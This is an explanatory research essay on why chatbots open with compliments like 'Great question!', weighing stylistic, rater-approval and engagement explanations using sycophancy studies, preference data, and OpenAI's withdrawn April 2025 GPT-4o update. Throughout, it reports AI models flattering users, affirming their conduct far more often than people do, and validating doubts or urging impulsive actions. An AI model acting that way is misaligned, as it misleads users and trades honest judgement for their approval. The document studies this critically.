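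The method assumes that a feature deserves no reward, which is a poor assumption if people sometimes like a compliment. A developer might do better to label the complimentary answer as preferred in some of the added pairs, in proportion to how often people choose it. The correction also addressed the reward models, but it was the AI judges that strongly favoured flattery.

### Evidence that people do reward validation

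The evidence that human ratings teach flattery comes largely from older research. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an early collection of crowdworkers' choices released by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the raters also rewarded truthfulness.

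In another test, closer to praise, Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to mathematical problems, with or without a remark such as "I wrote the poem". The assistants were more positive about a text when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. In Claude 2, this tendency increased during reinforcement learning. The reward model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness, so those judgements may have encouraged kinder verdicts on users' work. But the tendency was present before reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that earlier training probably contributed too.

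They also tested whether the same reward model would score flattery above the truth. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they compared its scores for a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake and an answer that corrected it. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually beat the agreeing answer, but the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Some of the apparent preference for agreement was therefore a preference for fuller answers. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained corrections over the agreeing answers, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to spot.

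Bhattacharjee and colleagues reexamined HH-RLHF and two newer datasets. Chatbot Arena records votes by members of the public on answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment records choices by annotators in five countries. An AI grader rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. The last column below is calculated from the others and excludes pairs whose answers were equally validating.

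| Dataset | Preferred answer more validating | Equal | Less validating | More validating answer won, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

People chose the more validating answer somewhat more often, and often when the user deserved agreement. When users made correct factual claims, the more validating answer led by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differed more on mistaken moral claims, where the more validating answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

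A rate of 59% doesn't contradict the even split that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, because their interval reaches 60%. Also, the more validating answer in ordinary preference data may win because it is clearer or more complete, and the rewritten pairs were meant to remove such differences.

People may also react differently when the validation is for them. Cheng's finding that people preferred a chatbot that affirmed them comes from three experiments with 2,405 participants, who also trusted validating assistants more, according to Wu and colleagues. The chatbot validated the participants' own conduct in personal conflicts. They had more reason to welcome this than a Prolific rater reading a stranger's question about modern art. Approval of a person's conduct also means much more than a compliment on a question about file formats.

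### Pleasantries and tone in preference votes

The studies so far tested for features chosen in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers in seven datasets, and used a language model to describe each one. They estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. They left out queries with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so that correctness would not dominate the votes.

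In HH-RLHF, expressing affirmation or good wishes made no difference to an answer's chances of being preferred. Giving substantive advice instead of "brief enthusiastic affirmation" raised them by 6 points. In Chatbot Arena, omitting pleasantries and commentary on the answer raised an answer's chances by 5 points, but answering without "commentary, reframing, or small talk" lowered them by 6. Only 7 of the 22 Chatbot Arena features described predicted votes reliably, so effects of this size may be noise. The two features may also differ in ways that their short descriptions don't show.

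Tone had clearer effects, but they depended on the setting. An informal, expressive manner with jokes, exclamations and emojis helped an answer in Chatbot Arena. In PRISM, which has many conversations about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, that manner hurt an answer more than any other feature that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. The exclamation mark in "Great question!" might please one group of raters and annoy another. Wu and colleagues also cite experiments by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky in which readers often preferred *less* human-like text, which is evidence against the idea that people like any friendly touch.

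None of the features that Movva and colleagues list is praise for the user's question, but raters may still care about it. As the researchers point out, a dataset can measure a preference only for something that varies between the answers in a pair. If both answers open with "Great question!", the vote can't be used to tell whether the rater liked the phrase. Preference data from assistants that all share the habit would therefore contain little evidence about whether people like it, and training on those votes would do little to remove it. Praise openers might also vary in the data, but too rarely to be among the 32 features that the network learned for each dataset.

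### Familiar and pleasing at once

None of these studies compares an answer with the same answer plus "Great question!". Even a clear preference in such a test would not show its cause, because the phrase fits two categories in Wu and colleagues' taxonomy: "stock framing", which includes repeated openings, and "praise and validation", which includes routine approval of a question.

The same problem appears in the equation for the reward. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the advantage of the familiar compliment is

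difference in reward = effect of familiarity + effect of praise

and a vote depends only on the sum. Suppose raters choose an answer that opens with "Great question!" 56% of the time over one with an unusual opener that contains no praise. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward is about 0.24. If the compliment's advantage in log-probability is 7, as it was over "Shrewd question!" in the earlier example, the HelpSteer estimate attributes only about 0.04 of this to familiarity in an answer of 103 tokens. Praise would then seem to account for the rest. But if raters give the first sentence about six times the weight that its length suggests, familiarity alone could produce the whole difference.

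Changing the opener only partly separates the effect of praise from the effect of familiarity. "Shrewd question!" is praise and is much less familiar than "Great question!", but it is also more specific, so a rater might find it more sincere or just odd. "Sure!" is familiar and contains no praise, but it expresses willingness, which raters may like for its own sake.

The two effects may not be separate. A stock compliment is courteous partly because everyone recognises it as a courtesy, and mere exposure may add to its appeal. If raters find the praise pleasant partly because it is familiar, the stylistic and approval explanations describe the same preference.

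The AI judges' preference for sycophancy is just as ambiguous. They chose the sycophantic version in 75% to 85% of pairs, but this could itself be typicality bias, since developers train these models to write like assistants and agreeable phrasing may be highly probable text for them. A researcher could test this by repeating the comparison with openly released judges, whose probabilities are available, and checking whether the preference persists in pairs where the judge assigns both versions equal probability.

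## Evidence that praise is kept to hold users

The engagement explanation concerns how a developer uses its records of which users return. The best evidence for or against it would come from training and release decisions, which companies rarely describe. OpenAI has described one such decision in some detail because an update to GPT-4o went wrong in April 2025.

### How usage figures could select for praise

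The engagement explanation is most plausible if it doesn't require anyone to decide that a chatbot should flatter people. A developer trains several versions of an assistant and runs an *A/B test*, giving each version to a small group of users and comparing how the groups respond. If users return slightly more often to a more complimentary version, and the developer releases it for that reason, the chatbot becomes more complimentary even if nobody looked at how its replies begin.

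OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two points at which users' reactions can affect how a chatbot behaves. During training, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can serve as a reward, which changes what the model writes. Before release, OpenAI runs small A/B tests and uses ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" to help decide which model people get. Only the usage patterns measure engagement, since ratings and preferences record approval.

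A company with enough users can detect effects that no single user would notice. If half of all users return the next day, a test with about 157,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of half a percentage point in that share. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update.

Small effects can also add up over several releases. If each new set of candidates varies around the last released version, and the developer picks the candidate with the best return rate, then roughly

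expected rise in praise per release = ρ · m · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' rates of praise, ρ is the correlation between praise and return, and m is how many standard deviations above average the best return rate is likely to be. For five candidates, m is about 1.16. With invented values of 5 percentage points for σ and 0.3 for ρ, praise rises by about 1.7 points per release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Five increases of this size would raise the share of replies that open with praise from 12% to about 21%.

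Real developers also consider accuracy, safety and cost, so any drift would probably be slower. If praise doesn't affect whether users return, ρ is zero and there is no drift. The argument therefore depends on whether praise brings people back and whether return figures affect what a company releases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

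OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI gave a second, more specific explanation on 2 May. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. It calls this an early assessment and does not say how much each change contributed.

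OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations the company used for release decisions tracked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

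*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in an A/B test preferred the answers of one candidate version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

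This is where public evidence comes closest to supporting the engagement explanation. More users returned to a version that validated them more, and the company, which was tracking return rates, released that version despite an objection to the validation. The employees' account also fits OpenAI's statement that its A/B tests cover usage patterns.

However, neither OpenAI nor the Times says how large the increase was. Engineers had also tried different ways of improving the candidates' science, coding and intuition, so some people may have returned to HH for better answers. OpenAI said it made the release because of positive signals from users, which could mean that users approved of HH, returned to it, or both. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI later looked for the cause of the flattery and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That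 supports the approval explanation for how HH learned to flatter. The engagement explanation would then apply mainly to why OpenAI chose HH.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests that even users' approval may play a smaller part in other models. It tests every released checkpoint from three training pipelines for signs of validation, such as accepting the user's framing of a problem, and attributes sycophancy mainly to pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, which come before preference tuning. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, because a company can add a reward from live user ratings to a model that already validates people too readily. But a flattering model is not, by itself, evidence that its developer trained it on users' approval.

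OpenAI withdrew HH within days, which a company interested only in usage might not have done. But GG, the version it restored, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. So flattery can stay in a product because it comes with something else the developer wants, even if it doesn't increase usage.

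The episode also shows how a short test can mislead. The A/B participants liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users complained about it right away. The two groups probably differed, and people who complain in public may not be typical. Repetition may matter too, since someone might enjoy compliments in the first few conversations but tire of them after fifty, when a short test would already be over.

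None of these accounts gives the share of HH's answers that opened with praise. HH is evidence about excessive validation in general, and "Great question" may have contributed little to its results.

### OpenAI's choice of "Good question"

OpenAI has said that it wanted a model to use praise openers. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users found it cold. OpenAI then announced on X that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier" because of feedback that it had felt too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the post, which gave "Good question" and "Great start" as examples of the new tone. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would use such phrases more often.

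The announcement shows that OpenAI decided to include the compliment in this version of GPT-5, so the stylistic explanation, which requires no decision by anyone, cannot fully account for it. Typicality bias may still have mattered earlier, since OpenAI chose a very familiar phrase that the model may already have been inclined to use. The announcement also doesn't explain why GPT-4o had the habit before August 2025, or why users saw it in Claude and Gemini.

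OpenAI's motive is less clear. It said it was responding to feedback about formality, and its post does not mention how often users return. A company might respond to such feedback because it wants people to enjoy the product, because it fears they will leave, or for both reasons. A deliberate choice of "Good question" would be consistent with either motive.

By October 2025, OpenAI's management was connecting the chatbot's manner with its popularity. That month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company was under more competitive pressure than ever and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute this to four employees who had seen the message. But Turley wrote the message about two months after OpenAI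 made GPT-5 warmer, so it is weak evidence about the reason for that change.

OpenAI also said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality. Praise openers could still have become much more common, because a sycophancy score may not count them. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a developer complained that "Great question!" was now "leaking into responses" where it had not appeared before. This is one person's impression, with no count from before or after the change. The developer did not know whether the change applied only to the ChatGPT app or also to the interface that other companies build on.

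### Validation and willingness to return

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on whether validation makes people want to come back. It compares 11 models with people and reports the three experiments behind the finding that people prefer a chatbot that affirms them. All 2,405 participants were in the United States.

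The comparison found that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49% is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the research, gives the rates for one of the three sets of prompts, about 3,000 requests for personal advice. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of their answers and the models did so in 87% on average, a difference of about 48 points. The models therefore endorsed the user's action more than twice as often as people did.

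Those rates exclude the majority of answers, which neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected what the user had done. Based on the preprint's counts for all answers, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action about 25% of the time and people about 12%. The models still did so about twice as often, but the gap shrinks to 13 points, and two of the models, Mistral 7B and Qwen, no longer exceeded the human rate, according to the preprint.

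The experiments are more relevant to engagement. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half used a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified, and half used a version instructed to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified. Participants who used the validating version rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions 13% higher, a difference of 0.61 on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of its answers and their trust in it were also about 8% to 9% higher. In the other two experiments, participants read a single reply to an imagined dilemma, and the differences were in the same direction.

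Participants in the experiments met either a chatbot that took their side or one that took the opposite side, with no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from people avoiding a chatbot that condemned them. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral comparison is hard to design because people often read neutral replies as quietly supportive. But the experiments did not compare a compliment with no compliment, which is the choice a developer faces when deciding whether to add "Great question". Participants also reported only what they expected to do, while the employees' account of HH concerns what users did.

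The chatbots also validated people's conduct, which matters more to people than a compliment on a question. One of the imagined-dilemma experiments came closest to testing praise openers. Half of its 804 participants read a reply in a warm style, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you", and half read a more machine-like reply. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, the warm style had no significant effect of its own on willingness to return.

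The preprint's estimates suggest that warmth might have reduced the effect of validation. A validating reply raised willingness to return by an estimated 0.83 points in the machine-like style, but by only about 0.26 in the warm style. If a friendly manner is enough to keep people from leaving after criticism, agreeing with them would add less. But the difference between the two effects was barely significant in the preprint, and the journal article does not report it as significant for willingness to return, so the result only justifies running a larger experiment on tone.

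In a summary printed with the article, the journal's editor describes sycophancy as "designed to increase user engagement". The experiments do not support that statement, because they measured how people react to validation and included no evidence about what any developer intended. The researchers themselves make a weaker claim, warning of perverse incentives.

### Flattery that people see through

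Many users recognise "Great question!" as a formula, but research on advertising suggests that flattery can influence even people who see through it. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* summarises experiments from Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta's "Insincere Flattery Actually Works" (2010). "Insincere Flattery Actually Works" distinguished a person's considered opinion of a flatterer, the *explicit attitude*, from the immediate reaction, the *implicit attitude*. People who noticed an ulterior motive corrected their considered opinion, but their immediate reaction remained and had more influence on what followed.

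In one of Chan and Sengupta's studies, 55 students received a leaflet from a fictional department store that blatantly flattered them. According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where they did the research, Chan and Sengupta measured the students' instant and considered responses to the store, and three days later asked again about their attitudes and whether they would buy there. Scientific American reports that they hypothesised that flattery works even on people who recognise the technique.

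If the same is true of chatbots, complaints about "Great question" would not show that the phrase fails to hold users. Someone could find it ridiculous and still leave feeling slightly better about the product. But the experiment differs from ordinary chatbot use in ways that could matter a great deal. The students knew nothing else about the store, since it didn't exist, while a user can judge a chatbot by its answer. The students also read only one leaflet, while a regular user may see the same compliment several times a day, and repetition could make it more comfortable or weaken its effect.

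People may also recognise flattery in general without noticing it in their own case. Dan Jurafsky, senior author of the *Science* article, said in a Stanford University report (2026) that users know models flatter them. Yet in his group's experiments, 7% of participants who talked to the validating chatbot described it as objective or unbiased in their written impressions, compared with 8% of those who talked to the critical one.

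Some users have said they want the warmth. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some protested, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day, which it estimates could be about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, who numbered 800 million in late 2025, it would be 800,000. These users were a small minority either way, and those who protested missed the model's whole personality, of which compliments were only one part.

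An average return rate can hide such differences between users. Suppose a praise opener raises daily return by 1 percentage point among the 80% of users who like it or don't mind it, and lowers it by 4 points among the 20% who dislike it. The two effects cancel, so an A/B test would show no overall effect. A developer that wanted to use praise to retain users would do better to show it only to those who respond well. OpenAI has since let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid". This option could serve the same purpose, or it could simply give people what they ask for.

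### Developers' rules and what outsiders can check

Developers have written rules against flattery. OpenAI says its *Model Spec*, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model not to flatter users or optimise for engagement or reliance.

A rule against sycophancy does not guarantee that a model will follow it, as the GPT-4o update showed. OpenAI had identified sycophancy as something for ChatGPT to avoid before it released the update, but its release process did not test for it. OpenAI has acknowledged that stating goals is not enough without strong evaluations. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release, and publish known limitations with its updates.

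The rules also allow praise openers. OpenAI said "Good question" was not flattery, so by that definition a model could use the phrase constantly without breaking a rule against sycophancy. An outsider who disagreed would have to show that the questions did not deserve the compliment.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is reasonable, since people do return to useful tools, but a return rate does not distinguish users who came back for good answers from those who came back for praise. A company that relied on it could therefore select for compliments even if it aimed only for usefulness.

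*DarkBench* (2025), by Kran and colleagues, treats flattery as a dark pattern. Its 660 prompts test chatbots for six kinds of manipulative behaviour. Sycophancy and user retention are separate categories, so a model can do badly on one and well on the other. Because the benchmark scores what models write, a poor score for sycophancy can show that a model flatters people, but not that its developer kept the flattery because it increased use.

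Outsiders can check part of this explanation by reading the published rules, sampling a model's answers before and after an update, and counting the praise openers. If someone had done this with GPT-5 in August 2025, there would now be a figure for how much more often it said "Good question" after OpenAI made it warmer.

Outsiders cannot see which candidates a company rejected, how much weight each reward had, or what the A/B tests showed. Most of what the public knows about HH comes from the company's explanation of its own mistake and from employees whom the Times did not name. The two accounts agree on the main events, which makes them more credible. But neither compares how often users return after answers with and without a compliment, which is the evidence most needed to support the engagement explanation of "Great question."

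## Comparisons and interventions that separate the explanations

Outsiders can compare models, ban the compliment, or retrain an open model, although they cannot see how often users return. The three explanations predict different results for several of these tests.

### What each explanation predicts

| Question | Stylistic | Approval | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does praise track the quality of the question? | Hardly, since a habit ignores merit | Partly, if raters prefer deserved praise | Only if deserved praise brings more users back |
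| Is the wording fixed or varied? | Fixed, alongside equally fixed openers without praise | Varied, since many compliments can please | Whatever did best in the company's tests |
| Does it appear in models with no consumer product? | Yes, if compliments were common before preference tuning | Yes, if raters liked praise | No, unless the model learned from a commercial assistant |
| Does it rise when user feedback enters training? | Only as much as other familiar openers | Yes, and more than equally familiar openers without praise | Not from ratings alone, but it rises if return rates decide releases |
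| What replaces it when someone bans it? | The next most familiar opener, with or without praise | Another compliment | Nothing in particular, unless use falls and the company restores it |

Comparing questions of different quality does the least to separate the three explanations, because all of them allow praise that ignores merit. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise rose weakly with merit in GPT-5.4 and their other three models. From the least to the most deserving tenth of cases, average praise rose about fourfold for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.8-fold for Qwen3 30B and 2.4-fold for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A phrase that a model added regardless of merit would not show this rise. But these figures cover the whole answer, so a model could still use a fixed opener and vary only its later praise with merit.

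Fixed wording is better evidence of narrowing, but typicality bias could also be selecting one phrase from compliments that raters had made common.

A model with no consumer product is a useful comparison only if it did not learn from a model that has one. Olmo 3 doesn't qualify, since some of its example answers came from GPT models. A model whose example answers and ratings all came from people would be a cleaner comparison.

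Counting openers before and after the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew would have helped test the role of user feedback by showing whether "Great question" increased in frequency more than "Sure!" did.

### Habits that flatter nobody

Some verbal tics contain no praise, so they show what training can produce without a reward for flattery. Wu and colleagues describe work by Juzek and Ward (2024), who identified 21 such overused words by examining trends in scientific abstracts and comparing human abstracts with ones that GPT-3.5 wrote. Comparisons between models suggested that preference training contributed to the overuse. An exploratory study with human participants did not establish the mechanism.

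Character names are a more extreme case. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, found the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often in stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B as in human text. The name doesn't flatter the reader, so approval of praise cannot explain its overuse. Typicality bias is also a poor explanation, since raters would seldom have seen the name before.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, which covers 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages, adds to this doubt. In English, Spanish and German, none of the stories' five most common names was among the top five in the national or city birth register used for comparison. In French, "Leo" was first on both lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of births. Birth registers are an imperfect baseline for fiction, and a base model might assign "Elara" a fairly high probability in a fantasy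 story. Typicality bias therefore remains possible, but example stories could explain the habit without it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a different habit, ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin", to a reward. The word became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after GPT-5.1 launched, usually as part of a metaphor. OpenAI later found that "Nerdy", a playful personality users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest.

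OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without mentions of creatures. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Mentioning creatures such as goblins was one way of sounding playful, and training unintentionally reinforced it along with the playfulness.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a loop in which the model writes answers containing the tic, some of them become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training makes the tic more common. The released GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and many of its fine-tuning examples contained them.

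Praise could spread in the same way. If a reward for warmth happened to favour "Great question" in a friendly personality, the phrase could then appear in ordinary answers. If so, a developer should find it concentrated in the friendly personality at first, and then see its use elsewhere rise along with its use there. In its investigation, which covered creatures, OpenAI did not report such a check for compliments.

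The goblins are an imperfect control because OpenAI created the Nerdy personality for users who would enjoy it. A wish to please users may have contributed indirectly to the goblins, even though OpenAI did not intend them.

These cases show that a model can repeat a phrase without anyone having wanted it to. Repetition alone is therefore weak evidence that raters like compliments. But the cases don't show that "Great question" also began as an accident, because raters have a reason to reward compliments that they don't have to reward the name "Elara".

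Paech and colleagues' measure of overuse could help to separate the two possibilities:

overuse = frequency in model text ÷ frequency in human text

A researcher could compare how often an opener appears in the first sentences of a model's answers and of human answers to similar questions. Suppose "Great question" is 20 times as common in the model's answers. If "Sure!" is also 20 times as common, a general narrowing towards stock openers would be enough to explain both. If "Sure!" is only three times as common, something else probably favours the praise. The researcher should choose two openers that were equally common before preference tuning, because sharpening boosts more common openers more.

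### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, *Verbalized Sampling*, in which the user asks for several answers together with their probabilities. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to each kind of request. The most typical reply to a request for one coffee joke is one particular joke, but a typical reply to a request for five jokes with probabilities contains five different jokes.

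In creative writing, the technique produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as an ordinary request. It improved human evaluation scores by 25.7% and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models tended to gain more. Zhang and colleagues also tested simulated dialogue, synthetic data, open-ended questions, random numbers, commonsense reasoning and safety, but they did not test how ordinary answers open.

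The results show that alternative openings remain in the model after preference tuning, as the formula for the optimum of that tuning predicts, but not why one opening became dominant. A model that praises because raters liked praise would also retain other openings, so a gain in variety would be compatible with both the stylistic and the approval explanation.

A researcher could give an assistant a question and ask for five possible first sentences of a reply, with a probability for each. Five different compliments would suggest a general tendency to praise, while one compliment and four neutral openings would suggest that "Great question" is an isolated formula. However, listing openers is a different task from answering a user, and the model's stated probabilities may not match how often it normally writes each one.

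Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found the technique no better than a plain request for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it scored 92.8% for coverage with the plain request and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

The experiment on character names is closer to the problem of openers because it measured repetition across separate stories. The model first wrote a story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and software drew one set according to those probabilities. This reduced repetition by 89% on average. Placeholders alone did not solve the problem, which suggests that the reduction came from choosing among several sets. An assistant could likewise write an answer without its first sentence and then draw an opening from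 five candidates. For stories, the full method used about 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request, which would be a large increase just to avoid a two-word opener.

### Banning the phrase

A general instruction to avoid a habit can have little effect. In the fiction experiment, models told to avoid clichéd names repeated names about as often as before. When the researchers instead listed and banned each model's 20 most common names, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to about 1.6%.

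After the ban, the models favoured new names. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, used "Hemlock" 44 times, and Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before the ban, called 78 of them "Zorvath". The researchers call this a *balloon effect* and write that the new names concentrate "just as heavily" as the old ones, but their averages show a smaller effect. The banned names' contribution to repetition fell by 6.8 percentage points, while that of other names rose by about one point. Another drawback was that the share of characters in English stories with names found in the American register fell from 52% to 20%.

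In its published system prompt for Claude 4, from May 2025, Anthropic told the model never to start by calling a question good or great. A company that wanted these compliments to increase use would have had little reason to ban them, so the instruction counts against the engagement explanation for Anthropic at that time. It also suggests that the habit had survived training, or at least that Anthropic expected it to appear.

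The instruction may not have worked. Because the prompt is public, a researcher could test this by sending the model the same questions with and without the instruction and classifying the openings. The approval explanation predicts that other compliments would replace the banned ones, while the stylistic explanation predicts that the next most common opener would.

Direct instructions seem to be a weak remedy for sycophancy in general. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with yes-or-no questions and statements that expressed the same claims. Responses to statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy than responses to questions, which scored near zero. Rewriting a statement as a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

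That result provides little evidence about "Great question", because the phrase usually follows a question. Either the three models seldom used the phrase in this test, or the automated graders did not treat it as sycophancy. Counting the responses that open with the phrase would show which. It would also show whether the recommended rewriting of statements as questions makes the phrase more common, since it gives models more questions to compliment.

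Paech and colleagues' *Antislop Sampler* blocks phrases without changing the prompt. When a banned phrase appears during generation, the sampler returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. Banning an opener such as "Great question" would show what the model writes in its place.

A simple measure is the share of the remaining openings that contain praise:

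praise after the ban = (all praise − banned phrase) ÷ (1 − banned phrase)

Suppose a model opens with "Great question" 50% of the time, with other compliments 30% of the time, and without praise 20% of the time. If "Great question" were banned, 60% of its answers would still open with praise. For a second model with shares of 64%, 3% and 33%, the figure would be only about 8%. The first model has a broad tendency to praise, while the second relies mostly on one stock compliment. These figures are approximate, because lowering the probability of "Great" also suppresses openings such as "Great point".

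The researcher would need the same figures for the supervised fine-tuned model. If other compliments were already that model's next most common openings, typicality bias alone could explain why another compliment replaces the banned phrase. A rise in those compliments during preference tuning, relative to equally familiar neutral openers, would be better evidence for the approval explanation.

Paech and colleagues also use the sampler to train phrases out of a model. Wherever a banned phrase would begin, their method teaches the model to prefer several plausible alternatives to the phrase's first token, while keeping the rest of its vocabulary close to the original. They compared results for Gemma 3 12B using lists of 2,000 to 8,000 banned patterns.

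| Method | Banned patterns removed | Effect on writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Antislop Sampler | 100% | Slight improvement |
| Their training method | 83–92% | Within 1% of the original |
| Direct preference optimisation | 80–82% | 6–15 points lower |

The sampler makes writing 69% to 96% slower, so a developer might prefer to retrain the model. These tests used fiction, but a single stock opener should be much easier to suppress than thousands of phrases. A developer that dislikes "Great question" therefore has ways to suppress it. If the phrase stays in a product, the developer may want it there, may not have noticed it, or may have more important faults to fix.

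Removing phrases like "Great question" does not show whether the model still overrates what users write. Wu and colleagues warn that ban lists can change a model's wording without changing its judgements.

### Separating praise from agreement

Praise and agreement can change independently inside a model. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, using simple arithmetic and factual questions. They varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the answer contained praise, such as calling the question insightful. They then recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text.

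For each behaviour, they calculated a direction:

direction = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

Adding a multiple of this direction while the model writes makes the behaviour more common, and subtracting it makes it less common. If praise and agreement had the same cause inside the model, changing one this way should also change the other.

In Qwen3 30B, pushing along the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 9.3 percentage points, averaged over the model's layers. The largest change in agreement with either true or false claims averaged 0.4 points. In Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 38.8 and 7.9 points, so the separation was less complete. The directions were nearly at right angles in Qwen3 30B and similarly arranged in several other models.

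Vennemeyer and colleagues inserted the praise into the answers and did not distinguish deserved from undeserved compliments. They also note that they lacked a realistic benchmark for praise, so it is less certain that the separation holds in everyday conversations. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that training a model to resist false claims will also remove its compliments. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues similarly about other forms of sycophancy: two models with the same overall score can fail for different reasons and need different remedies.

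Praise could have its own direction under any of the three explanations, so the separation does not show where praise openers came from. A more useful comparison would add a direction for stock openers without praise, such as "Sure!" and "Certainly!". If weakening that direction also removed "Great question" but left fresh compliments elsewhere in the answer, the phrase would behave more like a formula than like praise. If only weakening the praise direction affected the phrase, the stylistic explanation would lose some support. Both results would describe the finished model, so a researcher would have to repeat the test at earlier training stages to learn how the habit developed.

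### Training a model to sound warmer

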